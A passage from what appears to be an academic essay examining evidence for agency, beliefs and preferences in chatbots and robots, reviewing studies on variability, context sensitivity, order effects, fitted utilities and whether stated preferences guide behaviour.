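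It is also unclear how much the ratings in such studies measure agency in general. In *Smart Human, Smarter Robot*, Ullman, Leite and colleagues (2014) showed people videos of the board game Battleship and analysed ratings from 179 of them. Some watched a human player and others a robot, once playing honestly and once cheating by moving a ship out of the line of fire. Cheating raised the human player's rating for intentionality from 5.02 to 5.81 out of 7, and the robot's from 4.91 to 5.29. Viewers must already have seen the human player as an agent when he played honestly, so his higher rating must mean something like "he did that on purpose". The robot's higher rating may also mean only that it seemed to cheat on purpose.

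Even so, the experiments with Nico and NAO suggest that an apparent motive matters more to observers than variation alone. A motive is a better basis for their judgement because it implies something about what the system will do next. A robot that wants to win and is willing to cheat should cheat in most of the rounds it is losing. If the three possible results of a round were equally likely, NAO would have lost about ten of its 30 rounds, but it cheated in only two of them. In the last ten rounds it accepted every loss. Its behaviour over the whole game fits a script better than a wish to win, and a person outside the room was in fact following a script to control it remotely. Players interpreted the cheating as they would have in a human opponent, and few people would count the times an opponent could have cheated and didn't.

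### When the variable thing is a person

The likeness claim implies that variable behaviour should make people seem more human too. In *How does Variability Affect Humanization?*, Wald and Risen tested this in five studies by showing observers graphs of a person's behaviour over time on a trait such as friendliness or shyness. Some graphs varied a lot and others stayed nearly level. Observers then rated the person on two kinds of mental capacity, which psychologists call experience and agency. Experience includes the ability to feel pain. Agency in this sense includes thinking, reasoning and self-control, which is somewhat different from acting on one's own goals and beliefs.

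Observers saw the people with variable graphs as more capable of feeling but less capable of thought and self-control. Their judgments partly fit both the likeness claim and the instability claim, but for different capacities. A moody friend, for example, may seem very much alive but not in control of what he does. Likewise, people who find an erratic chatbot "alive" might be attributing feelings to it rather than agency.

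This complicates the findings on gadgets. Waytz and colleagues averaged ratings of consciousness and emotions with ratings of intentions and free will, which could hide opposite changes in the two. But the ratings tended to rise and fall together in their data, so perhaps people distinguish more between these capacities in other people than in gadgets.

To separate variability from the observer's uncertainty, Wald and Risen also gave observers in two of their studies false feedback about how well they had predicted the person's behaviour. Variability affected ratings of feeling more than uncertainty did, while the results for thinking were mixed. These results fit poorly with the idea that people see minds mainly to cope with uncertainty, at least when judging other people.

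### Varied means and regular patterns

Infants have had little time to learn what machines are like, so psychologists have studied which movements lead them to expect a goal. Csibra (2008) showed infants aged six and a half months a box with no face or limbs that moved towards a target. The infants treated the box as having a goal when it varied its route slightly each time, provided that each route was efficient. Ma and Xu (2013) found that infants of nine to ten months take regularity as a sign that an agent was involved.

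In both of these seemingly conflicting results, the infants might be noticing something that would be unlikely without an agent. What is unlikely depends on the setting. If someone draws eight balls at random from a large container with equal numbers of red and yellow ones, the colours will alternate perfectly only about once in 128 attempts, so that pattern suggests that somebody chose the balls. A box on a track would repeat the same movement every time, so a track is an unlikely explanation when a box takes several routes and always ends up at the same place.

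Csibra's box also took different routes to the same destination. This makes it a better model of goal-directed behaviour than Asimo's mixed answers, which did not work towards any outcome. A chatbot that tries three different explanations until a pupil understands fractions resembles the box, whereas one that gives the pupil three different answers to the same sum resembles Asimo.

### Adding variability by design

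A very simple program can make a robot's variability seem human. In an experiment with the humanoid robot iCub, pairs of people took part in a game in which partners press buttons in response to signals. One person sat next to the robot. The other, in a separate room, sometimes controlled the robot's button presses, and a program controlled them the rest of the time. The program's reaction times varied over the same range as a human's but didn't follow the typical human distribution, in which most times cluster towards the fast end, with a long tail of slow ones.

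Participants could tell at above-chance rates when a person was controlling the robot, but they could not reliably tell when a program was, so the program passed the test. They seem to have relied on how much the timing varied and missed that the distribution of timings did not have a human shape. A statistician could have detected this difference from a long enough record of the button presses.

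This ease of imitation weakens variability as evidence. Suppose a person's timing looks human 90% of the time and an ordinary program's 10% of the time. Human-looking timing then favours a person by 9 to 1. If half of all programs add a routine that varies their timing so that it looks human 90% of the time, a program chosen at random will look human with probability 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5. The same timing then favours a person by only 1.8 to 1, but observers who have not heard about the routine will still trust the cue as much as before.

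Sampling already makes a chatbot's output vary, and a developer can increase or reduce this variation by changing the temperature. If users respond to chatbots as the museum visitors responded to Asimo, raising the temperature will make a chatbot seem to have more of a mind, even though it doesn't change the network or any beliefs or goals the network contains.

A designer can script an apparent motive too, as the cheating robots show. But a script covers only the situations its author thought of. NAO could change its gesture after a loss, but it would have had no other way to win if the player had covered its hand. If someone blocked a system's usual method and it still reached the same outcome by a route its designers had not prepared, its behaviour would be much harder to explain as a performance for observers.

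## How to tell sensitivity to context from incoherence

People who doubt that chatbots have minds often point out that their successes are fragile. When a model solves a problem but fails a slightly altered version, these critics conclude that it never had the ability its first answer suggested. *Deflating Deflationism* calls this argument the robustness strategy and compares it to the reasoning of a tutor whose student does well on her arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. She begins to doubt that he understands arithmetic, and wonders whether he cheated or memorised answers to questions she had used before.

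Applied to a language model, the argument has three steps:

1. If a model has a certain capacity, it should succeed at every type of task for which that capacity is enough.
2. The model fails at one of these tasks.
3. We should therefore be less confident that it has the capacity, because the capacity no longer best explains its successes.

The conclusion asks only for less confidence. How much less depends on what else could explain the failure.

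### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

Even the largest language models used to answer that "strawberry" contains two r's, when it has three. A model receives text as tokens, and a tokenizer may split this word into "str", "aw" and "berry". Because the model doesn't receive individual letters, it can get the answer wrong even if it can count, unless it has learned how each token is spelled. *Deflating Deflationism* therefore compares the mistake to a limit of perception rather than of thought.

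*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes such cases using the distinction between competence and performance from linguistics. Competence is a system's capacity to meet some standard under ideal conditions, and performance is how closely its behaviour meets that standard in practice. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly because of nerves despite knowing the subject.

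A competent model can perform badly for several reasons. The task may demand an extra skill. For example, models often did worse when researchers asked them whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" was the better sentence than when researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. A model may also have too little room to compute, and fail a problem that it can solve by writing out the steps. Or one process in the network may interfere with another, as when memorised sums disrupt a general method of addition.

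Tokens are only part of the explanation for miscounted letters. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o often failed to count the r's correctly in a test of 7,790 words, and attributes this to tokens. In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, on a much larger set of questions, and the models counted a given letter correctly 77% of the time on average. Success had almost no correlation with the number of tokens in a word (−0.05). It correlated more strongly with the length of the word (−0.21) and the number of times the letter occurred (−0.31).

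This compares words split into few tokens with words split into many. All seven models received tokens, so the comparison can't show how well they would count if they received letters. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) came closer to testing that in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* by building the spelling of each token into a small model's input. Access to the letters raised its share of correct counts from 12.6% to 27.4%, but it still got most of the answers wrong.

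Anyone who uses the distinction between competence and performance to excuse a failure should say what got in the way, and performance should improve once that obstacle is gone. Otherwise, the distinction could excuse any failure. Uzan and Pinter note that telling a model to spell a word before counting its letters helps somewhat. If a model spells out "strawberry" correctly and still counts two r's, tokenization is no longer a good explanation for the error.

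### Biases, familiar questions and definitions

People also have odd, isolated failures. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's, and we don't conclude from this that people can't reason. Early or small language models made the same mistake. Models also made a similar one with an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon refuses to operate on his injured son, because the boy is the surgeon's own son. The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and models gave it even for versions in which the mother had died in the crash. People are less prone to that mistake, but *Deflating Deflationism* suggests that both mistakes happen because the question brings a learned answer to mind too quickly.

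A correct answer may also be misleading if the training text contained the question. Developers rarely publish that text, so researchers write new questions and must decide how different a question has to be to count as new. Changing the names in a story may not be enough. Rabe and colleagues report that many models now answer the "strawberry" question correctly, but that small variants still cause errors in recent models. They give examples rather than a measured rate, but this is the pattern the tutor would expect from a student who had memorised the answer.

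It is also unclear how much to include in the definition of a capacity such as belief. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. If that discomfort is part of what a belief is, a system that never feels it has no beliefs. If a belief is only whatever lets a system make simple assertions, a very basic chatbot has some. Beliefs here are states that guide behaviour, so the discomfort isn't required, but it matters if a fact guides one answer and has no influence on a closely related one.

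To find out what a chatbot's answers depend on, researchers have to change the situation one feature at a time, because they can't learn this from a list of failures.

### How much of the variation the context predicts

Suppose researchers ask a chatbot whether a woman should take the train or the coach to a job interview in another city. The train arrives at 9:30 and costs £40, and the coach arrives at 11:00 and costs £12. She wants the cheapest option that gets her there on time. The researchers ask many times with the same timetable and fares, but the interview is at 10:00 in half the runs and at 15:00 in the other half. The chatbot recommends the train 95% of the time for the morning interview and 5% of the time for the afternoon one.

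If we count "train" as 1 and "coach" as 0, the overall average is 0.5. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that average, is 0.25. It has two parts:

total variance = variance between contexts + average variance within contexts

0.25 = 0.2025 + 0.0475

The average in each context differs from the overall average by 0.45, so the variance between contexts is 0.45² = 0.2025. The variance within each context is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The total variance is 0.25, and the time of the interview explains 0.2025 ÷ 0.25 = 81% of it. If the chatbot recommended the train half the time in both contexts, the total would still be 0.25, but the time of the interview would explain none of it.

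The totals alone would show the same even split in both cases, just as an overall average hid the if-then patterns of the children at the summer camp.

Consistent behaviour can also produce a low share. A chatbot that recommended the train 95% of the time in both contexts would score zero, even though its answers hardly vary. A high share can result from having too few runs. With ten runs in each of two contexts and no real difference between them, the context will seem to explain about 5% of the variance on average. With one run per context, it will always seem to explain 100%, since nothing can vary within a single run. This is like assigning every answer to its own fragment of belief. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the contexts in advance and repeating each one many times.

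### Whether the difference is relevant

Suppose the interview is always at 10:00 and only the order of the options changes. The chatbot recommends the train 95% of the time when the user asks "train or coach?" and 5% of the time when she asks "coach or train?". The context again explains 81% of the variance, but this time that is a fault, because the order of the words has no effect on when the coach arrives.

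Order effects of this kind occur in practice. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a question-answering system for research literature that chose the last of four options 22 times in 50, when chance would give about 12 or 13. Because the last option was always labelled D, the researchers couldn't tell whether the system preferred the letter or the position. They had it answer again with the options rearranged and took a majority vote, which raised correct answers from 42 to 46.

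*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) warns that average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. Suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 questions right, and after researchers shuffle the options, ten right answers become wrong and ten wrong ones become right. The score is still 80, although at least a fifth of the answers have changed. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) describes a check that uses McNemar's test to compare accuracy on a law-school admission test before and after shuffling. McNemar's test measures whether more answers changed in one direction than in the other, so with ten each way it would show no difference. That suits a study of accuracy, but a study of consistency has to count every change and compare the total with how many answers change when the model sees the same version twice.

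A model can also be too insensitive to context. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) cites studies in which models succeeded even though their instructions were irrelevant or misleading. In the altered surgeon riddle, the answer stayed the same even though the fact that settled the question had changed. A chatbot that recommended the train to everyone would pass any test that only changed the word order. A fair test therefore needs changes that should alter the answer as well as changes that shouldn't.

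### Who decides what is relevant

The facts determine whether the answer to a factual question should change with context. The number of r's in a word, for example, doesn't depend on who is asking. Consistency is harder to judge in choices. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

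*External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) discusses two of Amartya Sen's examples. In the first, a dinner guest takes nothing when one apple is left in the basket, but takes an apple when there are two. The extra apple seems to reverse her preference between an apple and nothing, which breaks a standard rule of consistent choice, but she is only being polite by not taking the last one. In the second, someone would accept a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because the guest learns something about the acquaintance from the added option.

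It is hard to know when to stop redescribing outcomes to make preferences consistent. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, discusses an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but he prefers mountaineering to staying at home. He finds cities boring and mountains frightening, but thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering. If we treat staying at home as a coward and staying at home for other reasons as two different outcomes, his preferences no longer form a cycle.

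Herb, an investor who wants only a higher return, prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He could defend these preferences by Maurice's method, saying that "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes, but anyone could defend any choices this way.

Broome's solution is to treat two outcomes as distinct only when they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one. Filipović objects that we can apply this principle only if we already know which preferences are rational. James Dreier proposed asking Maurice whether he cares about the difference. If he hadn't noticed the cycle, or had noticed it and didn't care, his preferences would be irrational. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, constructs cases that Dreier's criterion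 gets wrong in both directions.

Asking a chatbot for its reasons would be even less reliable, because it can produce a plausible reason for almost any choice. A better test is to remove the supposed reason and see whether the choice changes, as with the bird and the pinned worm.

The dispute matters less when a task comes with a stated goal. Herb wants a high return, and Fiat's return doesn't depend on which other shares he was offered. The traveller wants to arrive on time and cheaply, so the time of the interview is relevant but the order of her words is not. Researchers can write down which details are relevant before they see any answers. The result then shows whether the chatbot's advice makes sense as a means to the stated goal, but not whether the chatbot has goals of its own.

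Wording can still carry information that researchers overlook. According to *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025), a prompt also influences how the model interprets its task. "Would the coach be all right?" may suggest that the traveller wants to take it. If the chatbot favours the coach after this question, but not when she adds that she has no preference, it was probably responding to the hint.

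Close decisions need another check. Suppose the order hardly matters for interviews at 10:00 and 15:00, but for one at 11:30 the chatbot recommends whichever option the traveller names first 90% of the time. The order now explains 0.4² ÷ 0.25 = 64% of the variance. This might be harmless. The coach would leave her only half an hour to spare, and if the two options seem equally good, something has to break the tie. To test this, the researchers can cut the coach fare to £2. A chooser who thought the options equally good would now take the coach in either order. Someone who finds it hard to weigh money against the risk of being late might stay undecided after one cut, so the researchers should try several. If the order still determines the recommendation when the coach is much cheaper, or much later, it is not just breaking ties.

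### Repairing a contradiction

In 5% of the runs with a 10:00 interview, the chatbot recommends a coach that arrives at 11:00, and the traveller can point this out. A fair test of Lucas's criterion also needs unfounded objections, so in other runs, where the chatbot has correctly recommended the train, she wrongly claims that the train will arrive too late.

Suppose the chatbot changes its recommendation after 90% of the justified objections and 60% of the unjustified ones. Some of its corrections respond to the contradiction, but it also accepts unjustified objections far too often.

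The researchers should also test repetition. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) describes studies in which a prompt repeats or rephrases a claim without offering new evidence. If the chatbot rejects the traveller's false objection the first time but accepts it the third time, repetition has changed its answer.

A real repair should change the advice that follows. After switching the plan to the train, the chatbot should send her to the railway station and budget £40 for the fare. If it still tells her to be at the coach station by eight, it has changed one sentence without fixing the mistake.

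### Another route to the same goal

The researchers now tell the chatbot that the railway has cancelled the train. The only other option the chatbot has mentioned is the 11:00 coach, which is too late for a 10:00 interview. A chatbot whose advice serves the traveller's goal should look for an earlier coach or a lift, or suggest asking the employer for a later time. These suggestions differ from its earlier advice but serve the same goal.

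This test also needs a comparison case, in which the employer cancels the interview and the search for transport should stop. A chatbot that keeps recommending coaches was following the topic of the conversation rather than the goal. The obstacle should also be practical. If the traveller says she refuses to travel by coach, a chatbot that stops suggesting coaches hasn't given up on her goal, because she has changed what counts as a good way to reach it.

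An ordinary journey planner would pass much of this check, since it also finds another route when a train is cancelled. Its behaviour is well organised around a goal that its designers chose. Passing the check is therefore evidence against incoherence, but it doesn't show that the goal is the chatbot's own.

### People given the same task

A lapse is weaker evidence of a difference between a chatbot and people if people make it too. *SCOPE* (2025) reports that some language models, like people, tend to favour the first or last option in a list. Comparing models with people is fair only if both have had the same help. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study by Lakretz and colleagues in which people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in complicated sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had received none of these.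 When Lampinen gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as the people or better.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that experiments on people often include practice trials and attention checks. Researchers can also easily end up comparing a model's actual answers with those of an ideal human who makes no mistakes. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks why researchers should ignore performance errors when they assess people's competence but count them when they assess a model's.

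Suppose 100 travel clerks answer the same messages with the same timetable. For the 11:30 interview, 55% of their recommendations are for the option named first. The order therefore explains 0.05² ÷ 0.25 = 1% of the variance, against 64% for the chatbot, so the chatbot has a weakness that these people barely share. If the clerks had chosen the first option 90% of the time, the order effect would not have distinguished the chatbot from them.

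The chatbot may have beliefs about the timetable even if it does worse than people. Millière and Rathkopf warn against treating every difference from human thinking as incompetence, and in most runs the chatbot used the arrival times correctly. On these invented figures, it is sensitive to context when it chooses between a morning and an afternoon interview. If the order still decides the 11:30 case after large changes in fare, its advice there is incoherent as a way of serving the traveller's goal. One chatbot can show both sensitivity to context and incoherence, so the verdict applies to a kind of decision, not to the whole system.

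### Cases without a verdict

Role-play can make an answer impossible to judge. If the traveller asks the chatbot to play a miserly uncle, it may recommend the coach for the 10:00 interview. This conflicts with its earlier advice but suits the character, and an actor does not change his mind by saying a line. To see whether its usual advice had survived, the researchers could ask the chatbot to drop the role and answer again, but Shanahan and colleagues regard the helpful assistant as another role.

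Deference causes a similar problem. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) gave a model the statement "Paris is in England" and asked it where Paris is. The right answer was "England" when the model was told to rely on the statement, and "France" when it was told to rely on what it already knew. Without an instruction, a model that answers "England" might be misinformed or might be going along with the user for the sake of argument.

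The same is true if the traveller says that the coach now arrives at 9:00 and the chatbot recommends it. The chatbot may have accepted the new time, which would be right if she has seen a newer timetable. Or it may have a policy of deferring to users about their own journeys, without revising what it has learned about the coach. Both explanations predict the same reply, so repeating that conversation cannot tell them apart.

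## Controlled tests of language models' beliefs, values and preferences

Early controlled tests had mixed results. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, found scatter: models gave different answers when given the same reasoning problem repeatedly. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, tested the effect of irrelevant wording by rephrasing and translating questions about values. Larger models were about as consistent as people when a question was paraphrased. The models were less consistent on controversial questions than on uncontroversial ones.

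Moore and colleagues also found that models were generally more consistent before the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Consistency at that stage probably comes from the text the model learned from, so it is weak evidence that a chatbot has values of its own.

### Fitting utilities to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model's preferences were consistent enough for a single set of values to describe them. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to saving a child from a terminal illness. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the two outcomes. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they chose the most informative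 ones to test.

From these choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, which is a number for how strongly the model favours it. Because a model doesn't always choose the same way, each utility is a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing outcome x over outcome y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose a model's utility for a holiday has a mean of 1.5, its utility for a parrot has a mean of 0.5, and both variances are 0.5. The formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the holiday about 84% of the time.

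The researchers fitted the utilities to some of a model's choices and used them to predict its other choices. If a system chose by tossing a coin, the predictions would be right about half the time. The predictions were more accurate for more capable models. These models also had fewer preference cycles, whose frequency Goldstein had left open. For the largest models tested, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25% for coin tosses.

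The low rate partly reflects the choice of outcomes. Suppose a model chooses saving the child over a holiday 95% of the time, the holiday over the parrot 95% of the time, and saving the child over the parrot 99% of the time. Its answers will form a cycle in about 1% of cases, because it strongly prefers one outcome in each pair. A low average therefore shows that the model ranks very different outcomes consistently, but it is weaker evidence about outcomes the model values similarly.

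Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether irrelevant changes to the prompts affected the results. They translated the questions into six other languages, changed the punctuation, the phrasing and the labels of the options, and placed the questions after long extracts from software projects. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two OpenAI models, stayed strongly correlated across these variations.

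The order of the options mattered more when a model had no clear preference. In such cases GPT-4o tended to choose whichever outcome was labelled A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet whichever was labelled B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when a model has to choose. In support of this, they found that utilities predicted choices better when they averaged each model's answers over both orders, so that "always A" counts as an even split between the two outcomes. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar position bias among nearly identical options.

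Averaging would also improve the predictions if choosing by position were only a habit that takes over when two options have similar utilities. This makes little difference to finding preferences, as long as the model drops the habit when one option is clearly better, as in the test of the cheaper coach fare.

### Survey answers that depend on the format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. In one comparison, they listed the possible answers either from "not at all important" to "very important" or in reverse. In another, they asked the model to reply with either the number of an answer or its words.

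They converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, on which the average answers of people in 15 countries had a standard deviation of 0.114. Changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than that, so two researchers who used different formats might conclude that the same model had the values of different countries. The questions and available answers were the same in both formats, so this is a clear case of answers changing with irrelevant wording.

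A second experiment tested values indirectly. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters for technology jobs in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, to produce 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. The five models then judged the pairs. Changing the number of points on the rating scale significantly affected the ratings on five of the six dimensions. Rating the letters separately instead of side by side, asking for reasons before the rating, and telling the model that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach each significantly affected the ratings on three.

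Some of these changes are relevant to the judgement. A model that writes out reasons can do more computation, so it might reach a better judgement. Khan and colleagues expected the three roles not to affect judgements of the letter's quality, but a career coach might reasonably value an unusual letter that a hiring manager would find risky. They chose several of the variations because similar ones affect people's judgements too, but they did not test people on the same letters. The results show that a single format cannot establish a model's values, but they are weaker evidence on whether models are more erratic than people would be in the same test.

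*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) points out that a model may treat the wording of a subjective question, or the labels or order of its options, as evidence about how it should respond. The paper still concludes that nobody should call an answer about values a stable belief unless it stays the same when the question is reworded. It considers failures under paraphrase the most serious, because the expressed opinion changes even though the question means the same thing.

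### Whether the two results conflict

The two 2025 papers disagree most directly about how GPT-4o values human lives. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from the model's choices that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Khan and colleagues suspected that this result depended on forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries on a five-point scale whose midpoint meant "no preference", and it selected the midpoint every time. When they used a four-point scale without a midpoint, it favoured some countries again.

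Both findings can be true. Suppose a manager says she has no preference between equally qualified applicants from two countries, but picks the applicant from the first country 69% of the time when a rule makes her choose. She has a leaning that her statement did not reveal. Mazeika and colleagues likewise observe that GPT-4o may deny preferring one population to another when asked outright. If it had no leaning, its forced choices should have split evenly once the researchers averaged over both orders of the options.

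The size of the exchange rate is harder to defend. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of saving N lives in a country with a curve of this form:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Here *a* measures how much the number of lives matters to the model and *b* how much it favours the country. If two countries have the same *a* and their values of *b* differ by *d*, then one life in the favoured country is worth e^(d/a) lives in the other. If *d* is 0.69 and *a* is 0.3, the exchange rate is e^2.3, or about ten to one. Yet if both utilities have a variance of 1, the model would save one life in the favoured country over one in the other only 69% of the time.

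In this invented case, the rate is extreme mainly because the model's choices depend so little on the numbers. If *a* were 1 with the same leaning, the rate would be about two to one. A modest leaning and low sensitivity to numbers can thus produce a rate that sounds like a settled conviction, such as "ten American lives for one Japanese life".

*Mind the Gap* (2026) compared the values that models endorse in the abstract with the choices they make in particular scenarios, and found that the agreement between the two depended heavily on where neutral answers were allowed. When models could be neutral about the abstract values, agreement was much higher because weak preferences were excluded. When models could be neutral in the scenarios, many of them nearly always answered that it depends or that they had no preference, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. This doesn't necessarily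 mean that the models acted against their values, because models that rarely choose provide little data to correlate.

Mazeika and colleagues mostly measured something different from Khan and colleagues. They found a stable order among outcomes that differ greatly, while Khan and colleagues found unstable answers where the differences were small. The two groups do disagree about whether the fine details, such as exchange rates between countries, reflect the model's preferences or result from how it was tested.

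### Repeating the tests in 2026

Several studies have since confirmed that models' preferences are broadly coherent. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven newer models' preferences over religions, animal species, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices, and at least 88.9% in every case. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reported transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1.000, where 1 means the test found no cycles.

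In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether the utilities would persist when the task changed. They gave five models 50 outcomes modelled on those of Mazeika and colleagues. In four conditions, they told the model that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and that it had to choose between two outcomes to complete the piece. In the fifth condition, they gave it only the question. The model reasoned in writing before it chose.

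The overall order of outcomes barely changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order. But on average 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two of the contexts. Both figures can be true because small moves barely lower a rank correlation. An outcome typically moved by two or three places, and even if nearly all 50 outcomes had moved by three, the correlation would still be about 0.98.

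Exchange rates were much less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. In one striking case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared preventing AI self-modification with preventing one death in each of seven world regions. It ranked preventing self-modification higher for six regions when writing a school essay, for two when writing a video script, and for none in the other contexts.

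Trhlik and colleagues also repeated a study in which models compare countries on qualities such as beauty, culture and democracy. In Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task produced significant differences in 37% of their comparisons, while paraphrasing did so in 10% and changing the temperature in 5%. Random variation and irrelevant wording therefore don't explain the main effect, which came from the task.

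It is less clear whether this was sensible. A model helping to write a video script might choose what the speaker or audience would prefer, which would be ordinary sensitivity to context. The researchers did not separate changes in the model's preferences from changes in what it takes the user to want. If the choices express how much the model itself values a life, they are incoherent, because a life isn't worth more in a school essay than in a video.

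The changes had a pattern. In the comparison of countries, all five models moved towards the Global South when writing a video script and towards the Global North when given the bare question. The view that a model has fragmented values depends on regularities like this, where the task predicts which set of values will be active. The bare question that earlier studies used also turned out to be just one context, and often an unusual one.

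*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests whether the remaining conflicts are noise around one ranking. If they were, the paper argues, choices should satisfy a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. For example, if a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time, since C is even further below A than it is below B. The paper found that one ranking with random noise could not explain the choices of any model it tested. The conflicts remained when the researchers kept the wording and the order of the options the same, so neither was responsible.

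Luce's model of choice, in which sampled answers come from stable values, does not fit the language models in this study, because any chooser it describes would satisfy the condition. However, the condition is stricter than the paper acknowledges. A chooser with a single ranking can fail it if the utility of one option is much noisier than the others. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. The formula above then gives A over B 92% of the time and B over C 63%, but A over C only 74%. Mazeika and colleagues let every outcome have its own variance, so failing this condition would not by itself refute their model.

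Still, several rankings predicted the choices better than one did. The student's adviser, who preferred whichever meeting place was nearest that day, also had several sensible rankings. The comparison would favour agency if researchers could say in advance what makes a model use one ranking rather than another. If the ranking changes at random between runs with the same input, the variation is still scatter, but between whole rankings.

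### Whether stated preferences guide behaviour

A goal has to guide what a system does, but in most of these tests the model only says which outcome it prefers, and its answer has no consequences. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) therefore compared what models say they like with what they do. They let models move around a virtual environment and choose topics of conversation, and they varied the costs and rewards attached to the options. The models' statements correlated reliably with their behaviour.

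Tagliabue and Dung were studying welfare, and they remain unsure whether they measured it. The agreement between statements and actions is modest evidence for agency. A system that produced the two independently would not show it, but a model that had learned from human text that people seek out what they say they enjoy could produce the same agreement by continuing a story.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then do the ones they had chosen. It criticises some earlier tests of "revealed" preferences for only describing a hypothetical case, which the model had no reason to treat as a real choice. It found that different models had similar preferences. Mazeika and colleagues had already found that models' utilities became more alike as the models became more capable, and they suspected that overlapping training data was the cause. This similarity is what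 we would expect if the preferences came from the training text, but it doesn't show that they are unreal, since people who grow up in the same culture also share many preferences.

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model works harder for an outcome it prefers. They asked seven models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's piece won. Each task had two versions, one with an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking of outcomes and one with an outcome from the bottom third. Three other models, which were not shown the promised outcomes, then judged which piece was better.

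Across 8,400 such pairs, the piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, which is no better than chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. If a person ranked one charity far above another in a thousand choices but worked no harder to raise money for it than for the other, we would begin to doubt what the ranking meant.

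The models had room to improve, since adding a direct appeal for effort produced versions that won 76.8% of the time. The sponsor also affected their writing. When the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, the pieces were worse and won only 40.5% of the time against pieces written with no sponsor. So neither a limit on the models' ability nor a failure to take the sponsor into account explains the result. A model could still have treated the promise as part of an exercise, as a student might in an exam question.

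Zhou and Ackerman found that the promise did not change the models' work. If the preferred outcomes were goals, the promise would be relevant context and the work should have changed. The coherent rankings from the choice tests are therefore compatible with a system that evaluates outcomes consistently when asked but is otherwise little influenced by them. Zhou and Ackerman cite mixed results from Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences did predict which donations they advised and which requests they refused. Preferences may influence what models choose or recommend without affecting how well they work. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

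Language models may also answer questions about choices more consistently than questions about themselves. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) used five versions of each prompt, with irrelevant differences in wording, and measured how much scores typically varied between versions, as a percentage of the average score. Answers to a questionnaire about the models' values varied by 9.3%, decisions in concrete scenarios by 2.5%, and answers in two other tasks based on values by less than 2%. An interviewer who relied on the questionnaire would therefore underestimate how consistent the models were.

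### Beliefs under pressure

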